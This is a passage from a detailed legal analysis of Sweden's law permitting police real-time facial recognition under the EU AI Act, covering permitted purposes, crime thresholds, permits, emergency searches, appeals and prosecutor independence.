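The EU rules for high-risk systems will not apply to the software until 17 months after Sweden's Act took effect. Until then, EU law does not require two people to confirm a match, and suppliers do not have to show that their products meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements. The delay does not affect Article 5, so the police still need permits and an impact assessment. When the Commission wrote its guidelines, it expected a shorter gap and told police forces to carry out the assessment in the meantime.

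The gap could last longer for software already on sale. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new rules apply may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original AI Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Swedish police who buy early would therefore do well to write accuracy tests and a two-person check into their contracts and routines.

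### Why each country must choose

The exception in Article 5 only describes what a national law may allow, and does not itself give the police any power. If a member state passes no such law, the full ban on real-time use remains in place there. A government that wants its police to use the technology therefore has to ask parliament to pass one.

A national law may permit all three aims or only some, and must specify which crimes it covers. It may be stricter than the AI Act but cannot add new aims. The government must notify the European Commission of the rules within 30 days of adopting them. Notification does not mean the Commission has approved the law, but the Commission warns that a law may be unenforceable in court if the government does not notify it in time.

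This freedom makes differences between countries likely. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* raised the prospect of such fragmentation in January 2025. In the article, Abdullah Elbi, a legal researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, said the rule was "not an absolute prohibition" and needed to be well understood.

Sweden chose to use all three aims. Finland's draft law on facial recognition, published in July 2026, concerns retrospective use instead. From December 2027, the AI Act will require a permit when the police use a high-risk system on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. They must apply before they start using the system or within 48 hours of starting. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* proposes who should grant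 the permit and compares other countries' plans.

| Country | Method and aims | Authorising body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Real-time, all three aims | Prosecutor or court | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Sweden | Retrospective, suspects and convicted people | Prosecutor | Planned |
| Finland | Retrospective, suspects and convicted people | Separate unit in the National Police Board | Draft |
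| Czech Republic | Retrospective, suspects and convicted people | Court | Authorising body chosen |
| Hungary | Retrospective, suspects and convicted people | Not yet decided | To follow later |
| Denmark | Real-time and retrospective | None required by the AI Act | Opt-out from these rules |

Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on police and criminal justice. Most of the bans in Article 5 rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, but the ban on real-time police use rests on its power over data protection, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Under the AI Act's preamble, that legal basis brings the ban within Denmark's opt-out, so Danish police are limited by Danish law and other privacy rules rather than by Article 5(1)(h).

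The Finnish proposal also shows how much more freedom the police have with recordings than with live video. The permit rule for recordings has no list of crimes like Annex II, and the police do not need a permit to make a first identification of a possible suspect. In the Finnish Government's view, this exemption covers searching an airport's recorded video for a person whose picture the police found on social media. Finnish police already use facial recognition on recordings for crimes that can lead to prison, and they expect to need only about ten permits a year.

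The Finnish drafters considered giving the decision to a court but worried that courts would be too slow in urgent cases. They also considered prosecutors, but found it unclear how far the Court of Justice's case law on independence would allow that. Under their proposal, the person concerned would learn of the search afterwards and could ask a district court to review it. A unit inside the police administration may be acceptable for recorded images, because the AI Act requires only a binding decision that a court can review. For real-time use, the authority must also be independent, which would be much harder to show for such a unit.

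## Who may be searched for, and for which crimes

The government wanted to let the police use real-time facial recognition as far as the AI Act allows, so the Swedish Act's limits mostly follow the EU's permitted aims. Sections 1 and 2 define which police work and which technology the Act covers. Section 4 lists five purposes for which the police may search, and section 5 requires them to weigh each search against the harm it does.

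### Which police work the Act covers

Section 1, as printed in Svensk författningssamling, limits the Act to work in which the police handle personal data under the Criminal Data Act (brottsdatalagen), Sweden's data protection law for crime fighting. This excludes national security work, because the Criminal Data Act does not cover the Security Service's main work. According to the government's November 2025 draft, the Security Service would come under the new law when it assists in an operation that the Police Authority leads, or when the Police Authority hands over an investigation to it. The Act does not apply when the Police Authority takes over a national security task from the Security Service.

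Which rules apply depends on the purpose of the search. If a search by the Security Service concerned national security, neither the Act nor the EU ban would apply, even if the Service borrowed the police's software or asked another agency to run the search. The Service would still have to follow its own data protection rules and the camera surveillance law, but it would not be limited to the purposes listed in section 4.

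The AI Act lets countries permit a search to stop a terrorist attack that is foreseeable but not yet imminent. The Court of Appeal for Skåne and Blekinge pointed out that the ministry memorandum did not make full use of this option. The government saw no need to, since it treats terrorist threats as a matter of national security. The Swedish law therefore has no special rule on terrorism, and most searches for terrorists will probably take place under other laws.

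Swedish Customs also wanted to use the technology, but the government said it could not consider that request in this bill. Customs officers who investigate smuggling remain under the EU ban.

The Act applies in public places, a term with largely the same meaning in Swedish law as in the AI Act. Hotels, restaurants and cemeteries count, and shops count only during opening hours. The Chancellor of Justice, who acts as the government's lawyer and supervises public agencies, suggested a narrower term, which would have left the EU ban in force in some of these places. Westerlund argued in the Green Party's motion, *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150*, that surveillance in such everyday settings affects people's privacy and sense of security. The government replied that the police clearly needed to use the technology in public places and that the broader term was already common in Swedish law.

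### Voices and ways of walking

Despite its name, the Act covers more than facial recognition. Section 2 uses the AI Act's definition of real-time remote biometric identification, so the police could also search for someone by voice or by the way they walk. IMY, the data protection authority, considered the term "facial recognition" misleading for this reason. The government kept it because it thinks a law's title should be short and considers facial recognition the most privacy-sensitive of these methods.

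In its June 2025 reply to the ministry memorandum, Lund University's law faculty wanted the law to cover faces only. It warned that "other" biometric methods could include technologies whose risks nobody can yet foresee. The government answered that the police would mainly use facial recognition but might also use other methods, so it saw no reason to limit the law to faces.

Lund's objection is strong. The accuracy tests that support live facial recognition do not measure how well software recognises a voice in a crowd or a person's walk on an icy pavement, yet parliament has approved those methods in advance. Their use is still limited, because the kind of biometric method is a factor in the proportionality test and the Act gives the police no new right to collect material. To search by voice, the police would need a lawful source of sound outside the Act.

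### One particular person

Section 4 permits a search only for "en viss person" (a particular person). The police do not need the person's name, but they must have something that shows whom they are looking for, such as a picture. They may not scan a square for people who behave suspiciously. The requirement should also rule out a watchlist of people who merely resemble a witness's description.

The police may "locate or identify" the person they are searching for, although Article 5(2) of the AI Act mentions only confirming someone's identity. The government argued that the EU rule must also cover locating people. It said that otherwise the police could not look for a missing victim whose name they already knew, and the AI Act's reference to locating suspects would have no effect. Lund University's law faculty accepted this interpretation.

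In the November draft, the government also extended "locate" to include following the person after the first alert to see where they go. A few months earlier, the Swedish Prosecution Authority had welcomed the proposal on a different understanding. Åklagarmyndigheten's *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) describes the technology as a way to seize or take care of the target as soon as possible, not to watch someone over time. The prosecutors considered long-term tracking the truly sensitive use and believed that the law would not allow it. Section 4 does not limit how long police may follow a suspect, so any limit has to come from the tests of necessity and proportionality and from the terms of each permit.

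### Victims and missing people

The first purpose is to find people the police suspect are victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or exploitation for sexual services. Nobody needs to have reported them missing. If the police have a picture of a woman and learn that traffickers are moving her between flats in Gothenburg, they can look for her even if her family thinks she has an ordinary job abroad.

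Human exploitation (människoexploatering) is the least serious of these crimes. It means using coercion, deception or someone's vulnerable situation to exploit them in forced labour, begging or work under clearly unreasonable conditions. Lund's law faculty and the Svea Court of Appeal doubted that it belonged on the list, and Lund noted that offenders often avoid prison. The government kept it because the maximum penalty is four years, but limited it to exploitation concerning sexual services. The first purpose therefore does not cover a man whose employer forces him to work on a building site.

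When the police use facial recognition to find a victim, they must search for the victim and not for someone who might lead them to the victim. If they have a picture of a trafficker but none of the victim, they have to meet the stricter conditions for suspects.

Lund also warned that, because traffickers often force their victims to commit crimes, the police could search for someone as a victim and then use what they found against them for a minor offence. The government replied that the technology produces no new kind of incidental information compared with an ordinary search for a victim. That may be true, but the technology could make such finds more common, and the Act has no rule about how the police may use them.

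The second purpose covers missing people who the police suspect are victims of crime. The government gave murder, sexual crimes and forced marriage as examples, but section 4 doesn't limit the type of crime. The Swedish Commission on Security and Integrity Protection, which supervises police surveillance, objected that even a crime punishable only by a fine would suffice. The government preferred to let the prosecutor or court consider how serious the crime is in each case. It also wanted a low level of suspicion to be enough, since the police often cannot know what has happened to a missing person until they find them.

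The Act does not allow the police to use live facial recognition to search for a man with dementia who has left his care home if nobody suspects a crime. They would have to look for a legal basis in data protection law and the rest of the AI Act. If a witness then reports that two men forced him into a car, the Act allows the search.

Lund University's law faculty wanted the Act to cover searches for missing people who are not suspected crime victims, mainly so that the police would need a permit. It feared that searches without permits would gradually make this kind of surveillance normal. The government answered that the EU's exception does not extend to these searches. That explains why the EU's AI Act does not require Sweden to regulate them, but Sweden could still have done so. The police now have clear rules only for cases where they suspect a crime, and their legal position in other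 cases is uncertain.

### People about to commit a serious crime

The third purpose is preventive. The police may search for someone who poses an imminent risk of committing a serious crime, provided that the crime would endanger another person's life or physical safety. They do not need to suspect the person of having committed any crime, and the planned crime does not have to be in Annex II.

Concrete circumstances must point to a crime in the near future, but the crime need not be imminent. The government's examples include a person abroad with advanced plans to commit a serious crime in Sweden. If the police have the person's picture, they could get an alert when he or she arrives at the border.

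According to Justitieutskottet, the government's starting point is that a crime counts as serious if the specific act has a penal value of at least six months in prison. The penal value is the punishment that a particular act deserves, as distinct from the penalty scale, which is the whole range the law sets for that type of crime. Other circumstances can also matter.

This makes the preventive rule broader than the rule for suspects. For example, the police could search for a man on his way to beat up his former business partner, even if the assault would deserve eight months in prison and would not count as aggravated. Once he had carried it out, they could not use the technology to find him unless they feared another attack. The difference is defensible, because an arrest after the assault cannot spare the victim the injury.

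The threshold may still be too low for EU law. The AI Act requires a "substantial" threat, and the European Commission's guidelines connect this with serious bodily injury. The government rejected that reading because the Act does not mention serious injuries, but it accepted that the law should exclude minor crimes.

The November draft listed murder, serious assault, robbery, rape, arson, and serious cases of extortion and unlawful coercion as examples. The government wrote that list for an earlier wording, "crime against people's lives or safety". Under the final wording, a threat to publish someone's private photographs unless they pay should fall outside the Act, while a threat backed by a planned beating could fall within it.

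### Suspects and the double test

The fourth purpose is to find suspects so that the authorities can investigate or prosecute a crime. The crime must match one listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under Swedish law. The Chancellor of Justice thought the AI Act might require a minimum sentence of four years. The government disagreed, and the Act's English text and the Commission's guidelines support its reading, since both refer to the maximum.

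Some crimes in Annex II have obvious Swedish equivalents, such as murder, rape, kidnapping and aggravated assault. Others match a Swedish crime only in certain circumstances:

| Swedish crime | When it can match Annex II |
|---|---|
| Aggravated drug crime or drug smuggling | If it involves trade in drugs |
| Aggravated weapons crime or weapons smuggling | If it involves trade in weapons |
| Crimes under the law on flammable and explosive goods | If they involve trade in explosives |
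| Aggravated theft or burglary | If the theft is organised |
| Robbery or aggravated robbery | If the robbery is armed |

These conditions exclude some crimes that are typical of gang violence. A young man who carries a loaded gun in a shopping centre may be guilty of an aggravated weapons crime, but not of the listed crime of trading in weapons. Annex II also does not list causing an explosion, so if a gang blows up the entrance of an empty building, the police can search for the bomber only if the act also amounts to a listed crime, such as attempted murder or sabotage. The ministers who promoted the law spoke mainly of shootings and bombings, but its list of crimes covers shootings better than bombings.

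Attempts, preparation and conspiracy qualify if they can lead to four years in prison. An attempt can carry the same maximum sentence as the completed crime. For preparation and conspiracy, Swedish law allows more than two years only if the completed crime can lead to six years or more. Preparing a crime with a five-year maximum therefore does not qualify, but preparing a murder does.

A contract killer who has shot someone in Malmö and is trying to leave the country is the clearest case for using the technology. Murder is listed in Annex II, its maximum sentence is far above four years, and he may leave before officers can review recordings. The police could also have searched for him before the shooting, either to prevent it or, if they had enough evidence of the plan, on suspicion of conspiracy or preparation to murder.

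An ordinary thief, such as someone who steals phones from café tables on his own, is outside the Act because theft of that kind is not a listed crime. The government believes that theft by an organised group that breaks into homes is listed, but its reading depends on the Swedish text of Annex II, which lists "organiserad stöld" (organised theft). The English text has "organised or armed robbery", and robbery involves violence or threats. All language versions of an EU law carry equal weight, so a court would have to consider the purpose of the list. The Commission's view that burglary is not covered supports the narrower reading. Until the Court of Justice decides, it is unclear whether Swedish police may use live facial recognition to search for burglars.

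The police can also search for a suspect they know only from an image. Suppose a camera recorded an unknown man firing a gun outside a restaurant. The picture singles him out, so the police can put it on the watchlist. An alert would show where he was, but the police would learn his name only after stopping him or by other means. If the picture showed only that he walked past the restaurant before the shooting, it would not normally justify a search. He might be a witness, and none of the five purposes covers witnesses.

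Suspects can be children, and the government stated that the police may use the technology to investigate crimes committed by people under 15. The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) had asked for clarity on this point because children in Sweden commit serious crimes and are victims of them. The target's age is one of the factors in the proportionality test.

### Convicted people

The fifth purpose is to enforce a sentence for a crime that passes the same double test. A typical example is a drug trafficker who never reported to prison. If witnesses have seen him in a certain town, the police may use cameras there to find him. If they know which flat he is hiding in, the search is unnecessary and they should go there instead. A man convicted only of possessing drugs for his own use is not covered, because he has not traded in them.

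Section 4 lets police search for someone to enforce a sentence of probation, community service or forensic psychiatric care, as well as prison. The Commission on Security and Integrity Protection questioned whether the purpose needed to be so broad, and the government answered that the actual sentence would count in the proportionality test. Someone who misses community service can be a target in principle, but scanning a crowd to find them would rarely be proportionate.

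### How the wording of section 4 changed

The largest changes came before the November draft, in response to comments on the ministry memorandum. The wording below is a translation.

| | Memorandum, March 2025 | Draft, November 2025 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the search | Of exceptional importance | Absolutely necessary | Absolutely necessary |
| Target | A person | A particular person | A particular person |
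| Kidnapping and trafficking | May be a victim | May be a victim | Is a suspected victim |
| Exploitation | All forms | Sexual services only | Sexual services only |
| Missing people | Under the same point as other victims | Under the same point as other victims | Under a separate point |
| Risk of a future crime | Clear risk | Imminent danger | Imminent risk |
| Type of future crime | Against people's lives or safety | Serious crime against people's lives or safety | Serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety |
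| Suspects | "May be suspected" | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable suspicion |
| Attempts, preparation and conspiracy | Not mentioned | Included | Included |

Several courts and agencies had objected to the phrase "clear risk" (påtaglig risk). In the preparatory work for an earlier law on anonymous witnesses, it covered crimes that might be more than a few weeks away. The government accepted that this was too loose for an EU rule about imminent threats.

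The changes after November were smaller and, apart from the tighter wording on victims and future crimes, do not seem to affect whom the police may search for. The crimes for which they may seek suspects and convicted people did not change, although the Council on Legislation considered the law's scope too wide.

### An EU annex or a Swedish list

The Prosecution Authority supported the law but opposed defining the crimes by reference to Annex II. It wanted parliament to list the Swedish crimes, preferably in an annex to the Act. It argued that the police and prosecutors will often be in a hurry and will need such a list, and that the authorities will have to write one themselves if parliament does not. Eskilstuna District Court, the Chancellor of Justice and the Swedish Bar Association had similar concerns about whether people could predict which crimes the law covers.

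The government replied that Annex II is hard to translate into Swedish crimes. Some entries match several crimes and others match only part of one, so a fixed list might leave out crimes for which the EU permits real-time facial recognition, or include some for which it does not. Referring to the annex lets the prosecutor or court look at what happened in each case. It also means that parliament does not have to amend the Act when it creates a new crime or raises a maximum sentence. The government added that Swedish laws on air passenger data and financial information already refer to lists of crimes in annexes.

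That last advantage is also a drawback, because if parliament raises the maximum sentence for a crime in Annex II from three years to four, it also makes that crime eligible for live facial recognition, perhaps without discussing that effect. Future EU amendments to Annex II can also automatically change which crimes the law covers.

The prosecutors have the better argument for emergencies, when the police can start before anyone has granted a permit and an officer has little time to work out whether a burglary is "organised" within the meaning of an EU annex. A Swedish list could include conditions such as "if the theft is organised", which would answer much of the government's objection. Since parliament did not write such a list, the Prosecution Authority and the police should publish their own guidance, though it could not bind a court.

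### Reasonable suspicion or probable cause

Swedish law has several levels of suspicion. The memorandum proposed "may be suspected" (kan misstänkas), which can rest on fairly weak evidence and is enough to hold someone for questioning for more than six hours. The Svea Court of Appeal believed this level met the EU's requirements. IMY, the Commission on Security and Integrity Protection and others disagreed, and the government raised it to reasonable suspicion ("suspected on reasonable grounds" in Riksdagen's translation). This generally means that concrete circumstances of some strength point to the person as the offender.

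The Green Party wanted to go further and make probable cause the main rule. Westerlund acknowledged that the AI Act does not expressly forbid the lower threshold of reasonable suspicion, but argued that Sweden does not have to use it. The motion cited privacy, legal certainty and the technology's margin of error. Justitieutskottet briefly rejected the demand, agreeing with the government that most coercive measures in Sweden require reasonable suspicion.

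The committee's answer shows that the level of suspicion is familiar, but not that it suits a method that scans everyone who passes. Still, the argument about errors is weaker than it looks, because a higher level of suspicion does not make the software more accurate or lower passers-by's risk of a false alert in each search. It does reduce the number of searches and the risk that a correct match leads the police to an innocent suspect.

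Requiring probable cause would make little difference in many of the cases that the government used to justify the law. These often involve suspects whom a court has ordered the police to detain, which normally requires probable cause already. The requirement would matter more early in an investigation, when the police have some evidence against someone and need to find them before they can get more. Requiring probable cause except in urgent cases of murder or kidnapping would have met much of the Greens' concern without preventing those searches. It would also have been easier to reconcile with the Commission's stricter definition of a suspect.

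### What "absolutely necessary" requires

A search that fits one of the five purposes must also be absolutely necessary to find or identify the person. The memorandum used "of exceptional importance" instead, which many commenters considered a weaker test. The government thought the two phrases meant much the same, but adopted the EU's wording to avoid confusion.

The police may not use the technology routinely. They must normally have tried other ways of finding the person first, unless those would be hopeless or take an unreasonable amount of work. The November draft adds an exception that lets the police use live facial recognition when other methods would work but would be too slow.

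This exception makes sense for a kidnapped child or a killer on his way to the airport, but the police could make a similar claim in almost any case because speed is the technology's main advantage. Prosecutors and courts should therefore ask what would happen if the search took two days longer. If a convicted man has lived quietly in the same town for a year, the delay may matter very little. Westerlund made the related point that the words "absolutely necessary" already follow from EU law, and that their value depends on how strictly Swedish authorities apply them.

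### How to weigh the intrusion

Section 5 requires that the reasons for a search outweigh the intrusion or other harm to the target or "some other opposing interest". Only that last phrase covers passers-by, who make up nearly everyone the system scans. Lund's law faculty criticised the memorandum for paying too little attention to them, and the government agreed that the effect on other people should count. Other factors include the seriousness of the crime, a convicted person's sentence, and the harm that could follow if the police did not use the system.

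The test applies throughout the search. If the police expected a few hundred people at a station but thousands arrive for a concert, they may have to stop, even if the system could still help find the suspect.

The Bar Association argued that section 5 falls short of the EU's proportionality test, which also asks whether a measure is suitable and necessary. The government answered that other sections of the Act cover these questions. That is reasonable, because section 4 already requires a search to be necessary, and a search that cannot help find the person cannot meet that requirement.

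It is harder to dismiss the Greens' demand that the law specify which factors count and how to consider other people's rights. The government and the committee replied that nobody can give detailed guidance for every situation in advance. But the government had already listed the main factors in its comments on the draft, and it could have put them in section 5 without deciding how much weight to give each.

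## Who decides, and what happens in an emergency

Under the Act, the police need a permit for a search. A prosecutor or a court decides whether the search meets these conditions, depending on its purpose. In an emergency, the police can make this decision themselves, but only for a short time.

### Which searches go to a court

Where the Act covers the Security Service, it files its applications in the same way as the police. An application to a court normally goes to the district court for the area where the crime took place. Sections 6 and 7 divide the decisions like this:

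| Purpose | Who applies | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious crime | Police | Prosecutor | Nobody |
| Enforce a sentence | Police | Prosecutor | Nobody |
| Investigate or prosecute a crime | Prosecutor | Court | Prosecutor |

Neither section mentions victims or missing people, so who decides depends on why the police are looking for them. If the police are investigating a kidnapping and need to find the victim to solve it, a court decides. If they want to free a woman before traffickers exploit her again, they are also preventing a crime, so a prosecutor could decide.

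Many searches will have both aims. The Act allows a search for a victim only when the police suspect a crime, and Swedish police must normally open an investigation once they have reason to believe that someone has committed one. The search can therefore nearly always form part of an investigation, which makes a court the natural body to decide. This need not delay a rescue, because the police can start at once in an emergency.

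The court handles the application in writing and mostly follows the ordinary rules for coercive measures in criminal cases. Prosecutors and courts must decide promptly, but the Act sets no fixed deadline.

### What a permit must contain

Every permit must state whom the police may look for, the purpose of the search, the period and area it covers, and the reasons for the decision. The area may be no larger, and the period no longer, than absolutely necessary, and the period may not exceed one month from the day of the decision. The Act does not limit how many permits the police can get for the same person, so a search could continue month after month if a prosecutor or court found each time that it still met the conditions.

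The law sets no fixed limit on the area a search can cover. The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) particularly welcomed a statement in the ministry memorandum that a permit must sometimes cover the whole country and run for a longer period, until the police find the person. The final bill still made nationwide searches possible, which Westerlund called deeply problematic in the Green Party's motion. Such searches are also hard to reconcile with the European Commission's view that a search should not normally cover even a whole city.

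A large area also means more false alerts. Suppose a nationwide permit covered 200 busy places, each with 50,000 passers-by a day. Searching for one person would then take ten million comparisons a day. The British test of Corsight's software implies roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons, which would produce about three false alerts a month. At one per million, there would be about 300.

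A nationwide search is easiest to defend when a dangerous person has escaped and could be anywhere, but police who don't know where someone is will struggle to show why they need facial recognition in any particular town. Prosecutors and courts could limit most permits for such searches to railway stations, ferry terminals and other places a fugitive is likely to pass.

A permit takes effect immediately. If the grounds for it no longer exist, a prosecutor must revoke it at once, even if a court granted it. For example, if the police learn on the fourth day of a search that the suspect is in Spain, they must tell the prosecutor immediately, and the prosecutor must end the search. This safeguard depends on the police passing on information that may stop their own operation, and the Act does not require them to report at regular intervals.

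### An emergency, hour by hour

A man shoots someone in Malmö on a Monday. The police have a clear picture of him and reason to believe he is on his way to the railway station to leave the country. At 14:00 they start searching for him through the station's cameras without a permit.

Section 13 allows the police to start without a permit when there is danger in delay (fara i dröjsmål). In the government's view, which Justitieutskottet sets out in its report, they may do so if waiting could defeat the purpose of the search. The government also thinks the police should have more freedom the more important it is to find the person. Its examples include someone who is dangerous to the public and may commit more crimes, and someone who may leave the country.

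The EU's test, that getting a permit first must be objectively impossible, appears stricter, because the importance of finding someone does not affect whether there is time to get one. If a prosecutor on call can answer in ten minutes and the suspect's train leaves in an hour, the police should ask first, however serious the crime. The government argued that prosecutors can decide quickly, so the police should rarely need the emergency rule in cases where a prosecutor issues the permit.

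Only the police can start a search this way. The ministry memorandum would have let a prosecutor leading an investigation instruct them to do so. Åklagarmyndigheten objected that under Swedish procedure the police act on their own authority in urgent cases and then bring the matter to a prosecutor.

The police must document the search and why they started it without a permit. The Act does not specify when, but they should write down their reasons at the time, because later events may change how they describe the danger.

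Because the purpose is to investigate a shooting, the prosecutor must apply to a court, and the application must arrive without unnecessary delay and by 14:00 on Tuesday at the latest. The police need to contact the prosecutor well before then. If the prosecutor had everything ready on Monday evening, an application at 13:55 on Tuesday would meet the 24-hour limit but could still break the rule against unnecessary delay.

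The deadline applies to the application, not the court's decision. The police may continue the search while the court considers the case, so they could scan the station for more than a day without a judge's approval.

If the court grants the permit at 16:00 on Tuesday, the search continues within the period and area the court sets. The one-month maximum runs from the court's decision on Tuesday, so the whole search can last slightly longer than a month.

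If the court refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete its data. The prosecutor can appeal. The European Commission's guidelines would allow a trustee to keep the data during the appeal, but the Act does not provide for this, so the prosecutor could win after the police have deleted everything.

Deletion also cannot undo a stop or an arrest. The Act has no rule against using what officers learned because of an alert, and Swedish courts generally admit evidence even if the police obtained it improperly. A refusal protects passers-by from further scanning but may do little for a suspect the police have already found.

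The search could also end before the court rules, for example if an alert leads officers to the man on the platform and they check his identity and arrest him at 17:00 on Monday. With no reason to keep scanning the station, the prosecutor must order the search to stop. The prosecutor then notifies the court instead of applying for a permit, and the court decides whether there were grounds for the three-hour search. If there were none, the police must delete the data, even though they found the right man.

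The government's November 2025 draft lacked this last review. Adding it was an improvement because successful emergency searches will often be short. But the court already knows how the search ended, so a judge may find it hard to conclude that there were no grounds for a search that caught a suspected killer, even though the legal question is what the police knew at 14:00. The Act sets no separate deadline for the notification, but the 24-hour limit presumably applies because the notification replaces the application.

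Westerlund warned that the emergency rule could in practice shift the main check from before a search to after it. That would happen if the police began most searches without a permit, so they should publish the share of searches that begin this way.

The duty to delete data in section 16 applies only to searches that began without a permit and turned out to lack grounds. For all other searches, the Act doesn't say when the police must delete the templates of passers-by or the records of false alerts. The police must follow general data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than the purpose requires. Parliament could have added a simple rule that the system must delete a template at once if it does not produce an alert.

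### Why the decisions are split

The government considers real-time facial recognition an investigative method rather than a coercive measure, because the software analyses images the police already have. Swedish prosecutors usually decide on such methods when the police should not decide for themselves. Since July 2025, for example, prosecutors have decided when the police may use DNA-based genealogy in certain investigations. The government argued that facial recognition affects similar interests and often requires a quick decision.

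That reasoning would support letting prosecutors decide on every search, as Åklagarmyndigheten wanted. The agency warned that the police would lose time working out who should decide, and would need a new decision when events moved into another phase. Suppose a prosecutor lets the police search for a man who is on his way to shoot a rival. If he fires before they find him, the purpose of the search changes from preventing a crime to investigating one, and the decision passes to a court. The emergency rule solves much of this problem because the police can keep searching while the prosecutor applies to the court.

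The ministry memorandum proposed that courts authorise real-time facial recognition in investigations, because the ministry did not consider a prosecutor who leads an investigation independent of the police. Courts would also authorise its use in searches for convicted people to enforce their sentences. Åklagarmyndigheten disagreed with the ministry's view of prosecutors, pointing out that they already decide on intrusive measures during investigations and often find that the legal conditions are not met. By November 2025 the government had changed the proposal so that prosecutors would authorise use for enforcing sentences, but courts would still authorise use in investigations.

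Advokatsamfundet (2025), the Swedish Bar Association, wanted courts to decide on every permit because the technology intrudes so deeply on private life. Prosecutors cannot choose which cases go to court, because the purpose of the search determines who decides. In one of its arguments, the association mistakenly assumed that they could, and that they would do so only in especially sensitive cases, such as a search for a newspaper's legally responsible publisher.

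The Left Party and the Greens also wanted courts to decide on every permit. They argued in their joint reservation that more intrusive surveillance needs stronger legal safeguards. The government and the committee's majority replied that ordinary courts are typically unfamiliar with intelligence work, in which the police try to discover and prevent future crimes. Yet Swedish courts already decide on secret surveillance to prevent particularly serious crimes under a 2007 law, and they could do the same for facial recognition.

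A judge would add most to decisions about preventive searches, because the target may not have committed any crime and the decision depends on a forecast of what that person will do. A judge would add less when the police are looking for a convicted offender, because a court has already established guilt and the main questions are whether the search is necessary and how many other people it affects. The Act treats both kinds of search the same way and involves the courts only when the police are looking for someone they suspect of a crime that has already happened.

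The Justice Ministry proposed in Regeringen's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) that prosecutors decide on retrospective identification. If parliament agrees, police looking for a murder suspect would need a court's permit to search live cameras but only a prosecutor's permit to search the previous night's recordings.

### No public representative and no right of appeal

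The person the police are looking for cannot argue against a permit, because warning them would defeat the search. For some kinds of secret surveillance, Swedish law has a public representative argue in their place, but section 8 excludes public representatives from facial recognition cases.

The government compared the technology with secret monitoring of electronic communications, which shows, for example, who called whom but not what they said. Courts decide on that monitoring without a public representative. Facial recognition does not reveal the content of conversations either, and the government considered it less intrusive than secret coercive measures. The government also wanted a quick and simple procedure, and cited supervision by IMY, the data protection authority, as a further safeguard.

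Advokatsamfundet answered that IMY cannot act in every case. It also rejected the argument about speed, because requests to bug a room or secretly film someone can be just as urgent, and courts appoint a public representative for those. In the special court that authorises signals intelligence, a representative defends privacy interests even though national security is at stake.

The representative in signals intelligence cases protects the privacy of people in general, and facial recognition needs someone in the same role. A public representative could argue for a smaller area to spare thousands of commuters, which a suspect's lawyer, even if there were one in court, would have no particular reason to do. Appointing a representative would not have to delay an urgent search, since the police may start before the court has decided.

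The Bar Association, like the Left and the Greens, also saw a serious risk of conflict with the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A legal challenge on this ground might not succeed, because a permit does not decide guilt and a suspect can contest the evidence at any later trial. The practical case for a representative does not depend on whether such a challenge would succeed.

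Appeals are just as one-sided, because only a prosecutor who loses in court can appeal. The government replied that the AI Act does not require a right of appeal and that Swedish law does not normally allow appeals against prosecutors' decisions. It considered the prosecutor's right to appeal important because higher courts could then develop case law on a new technology.

That case law may become lopsided, because higher courts will hear cases in which a judge was arguably too strict but not those in which a judge was too generous. If a district court lets the police search an entire region when one station would have been enough, no one has both a reason and a right to challenge the permit.

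The Green Party's motion reports that the Bar Association and Civil Rights Defenders wanted both sides to be able to appeal. A public representative could have appealed without the target being warned, because Swedish law lets these representatives appeal court decisions in cases where they take part. Parliament left out these representatives, who would have been the only people able to appeal during the search.

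### Are prosecutors independent enough?

The AI Act requires a permit from "a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority". The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) considers Swedish prosecutors to be judicial authorities and points out that they issue European arrest warrants, which EU law also reserves for such authorities.

The Court of Justice has accepted that Swedish prosecutors can issue European arrest warrants, according to Nexus Security's *Is it possible for prosecutors from Belgium, France and Sweden to issue European arrest warrants*. But those cases tested whether prosecutors were independent of the government. German prosecutors failed because ministers could give them instructions in individual cases, which French law forbids, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2020) explains. A prosecutor who is independent of ministers may still be too close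 to an investigation to judge it neutrally.

The Court of Justice dealt with that problem in *H.K. v Prokuratuur* in March 2021. Estonian prosecutors had authorised access to phone records in a case against a woman charged with theft and other crimes. Such records can show whom a person contacts and where they go. The court's press release, *Dom i mål C-746/18 H. K./Prokuratuur* (2021), explains that EU law does not allow prosecutors to authorise this access in a criminal investigation. Whoever approves it must be a third party in relation to those requesting it. A prosecutor's office that directs the investigation and may later bring the case to trial does not meet this requirement, even if the law obliges it to look for evidence in the suspect's favour.

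This undermines Åklagarmyndigheten's argument that prosecutors should decide on every search because they can lead an investigation and still judge it independently. The government avoided the clearest conflict with the judgment by having courts decide on searches in investigations.

The prosecutor's independence is harder to assess in preventive searches. The prosecutor who grants the permit is not leading an investigation into the planned crime, because it has not happened yet. The government also noted that prosecutors do no intelligence work, and that it has previously considered them independent of the police in such cases. But if the suspect carries out the crime, the Act does not forbid the same prosecutor from taking over the investigation a few hours later.

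The Swedish Prosecution Authority (Åklagarmyndigheten) can assign separate prosecutors to intelligence cases and already does so under two surveillance laws. Parliament could have required this, and it would help, but it might not be enough because the Court of Justice objected to the role of the prosecutor's office, not only to the individual who signed the decision.

When the police are looking for a convicted person, the investigation is over, but the prosecutor's office was that person's opponent at the trial. A prosecutor who wasn't involved in the case would be a better choice to decide on the permit. The problem is more serious in a search for a kidnapping victim if the same prosecutor grants the permit and leads the investigation into the kidnappers, which is another reason to send such searches to a court.

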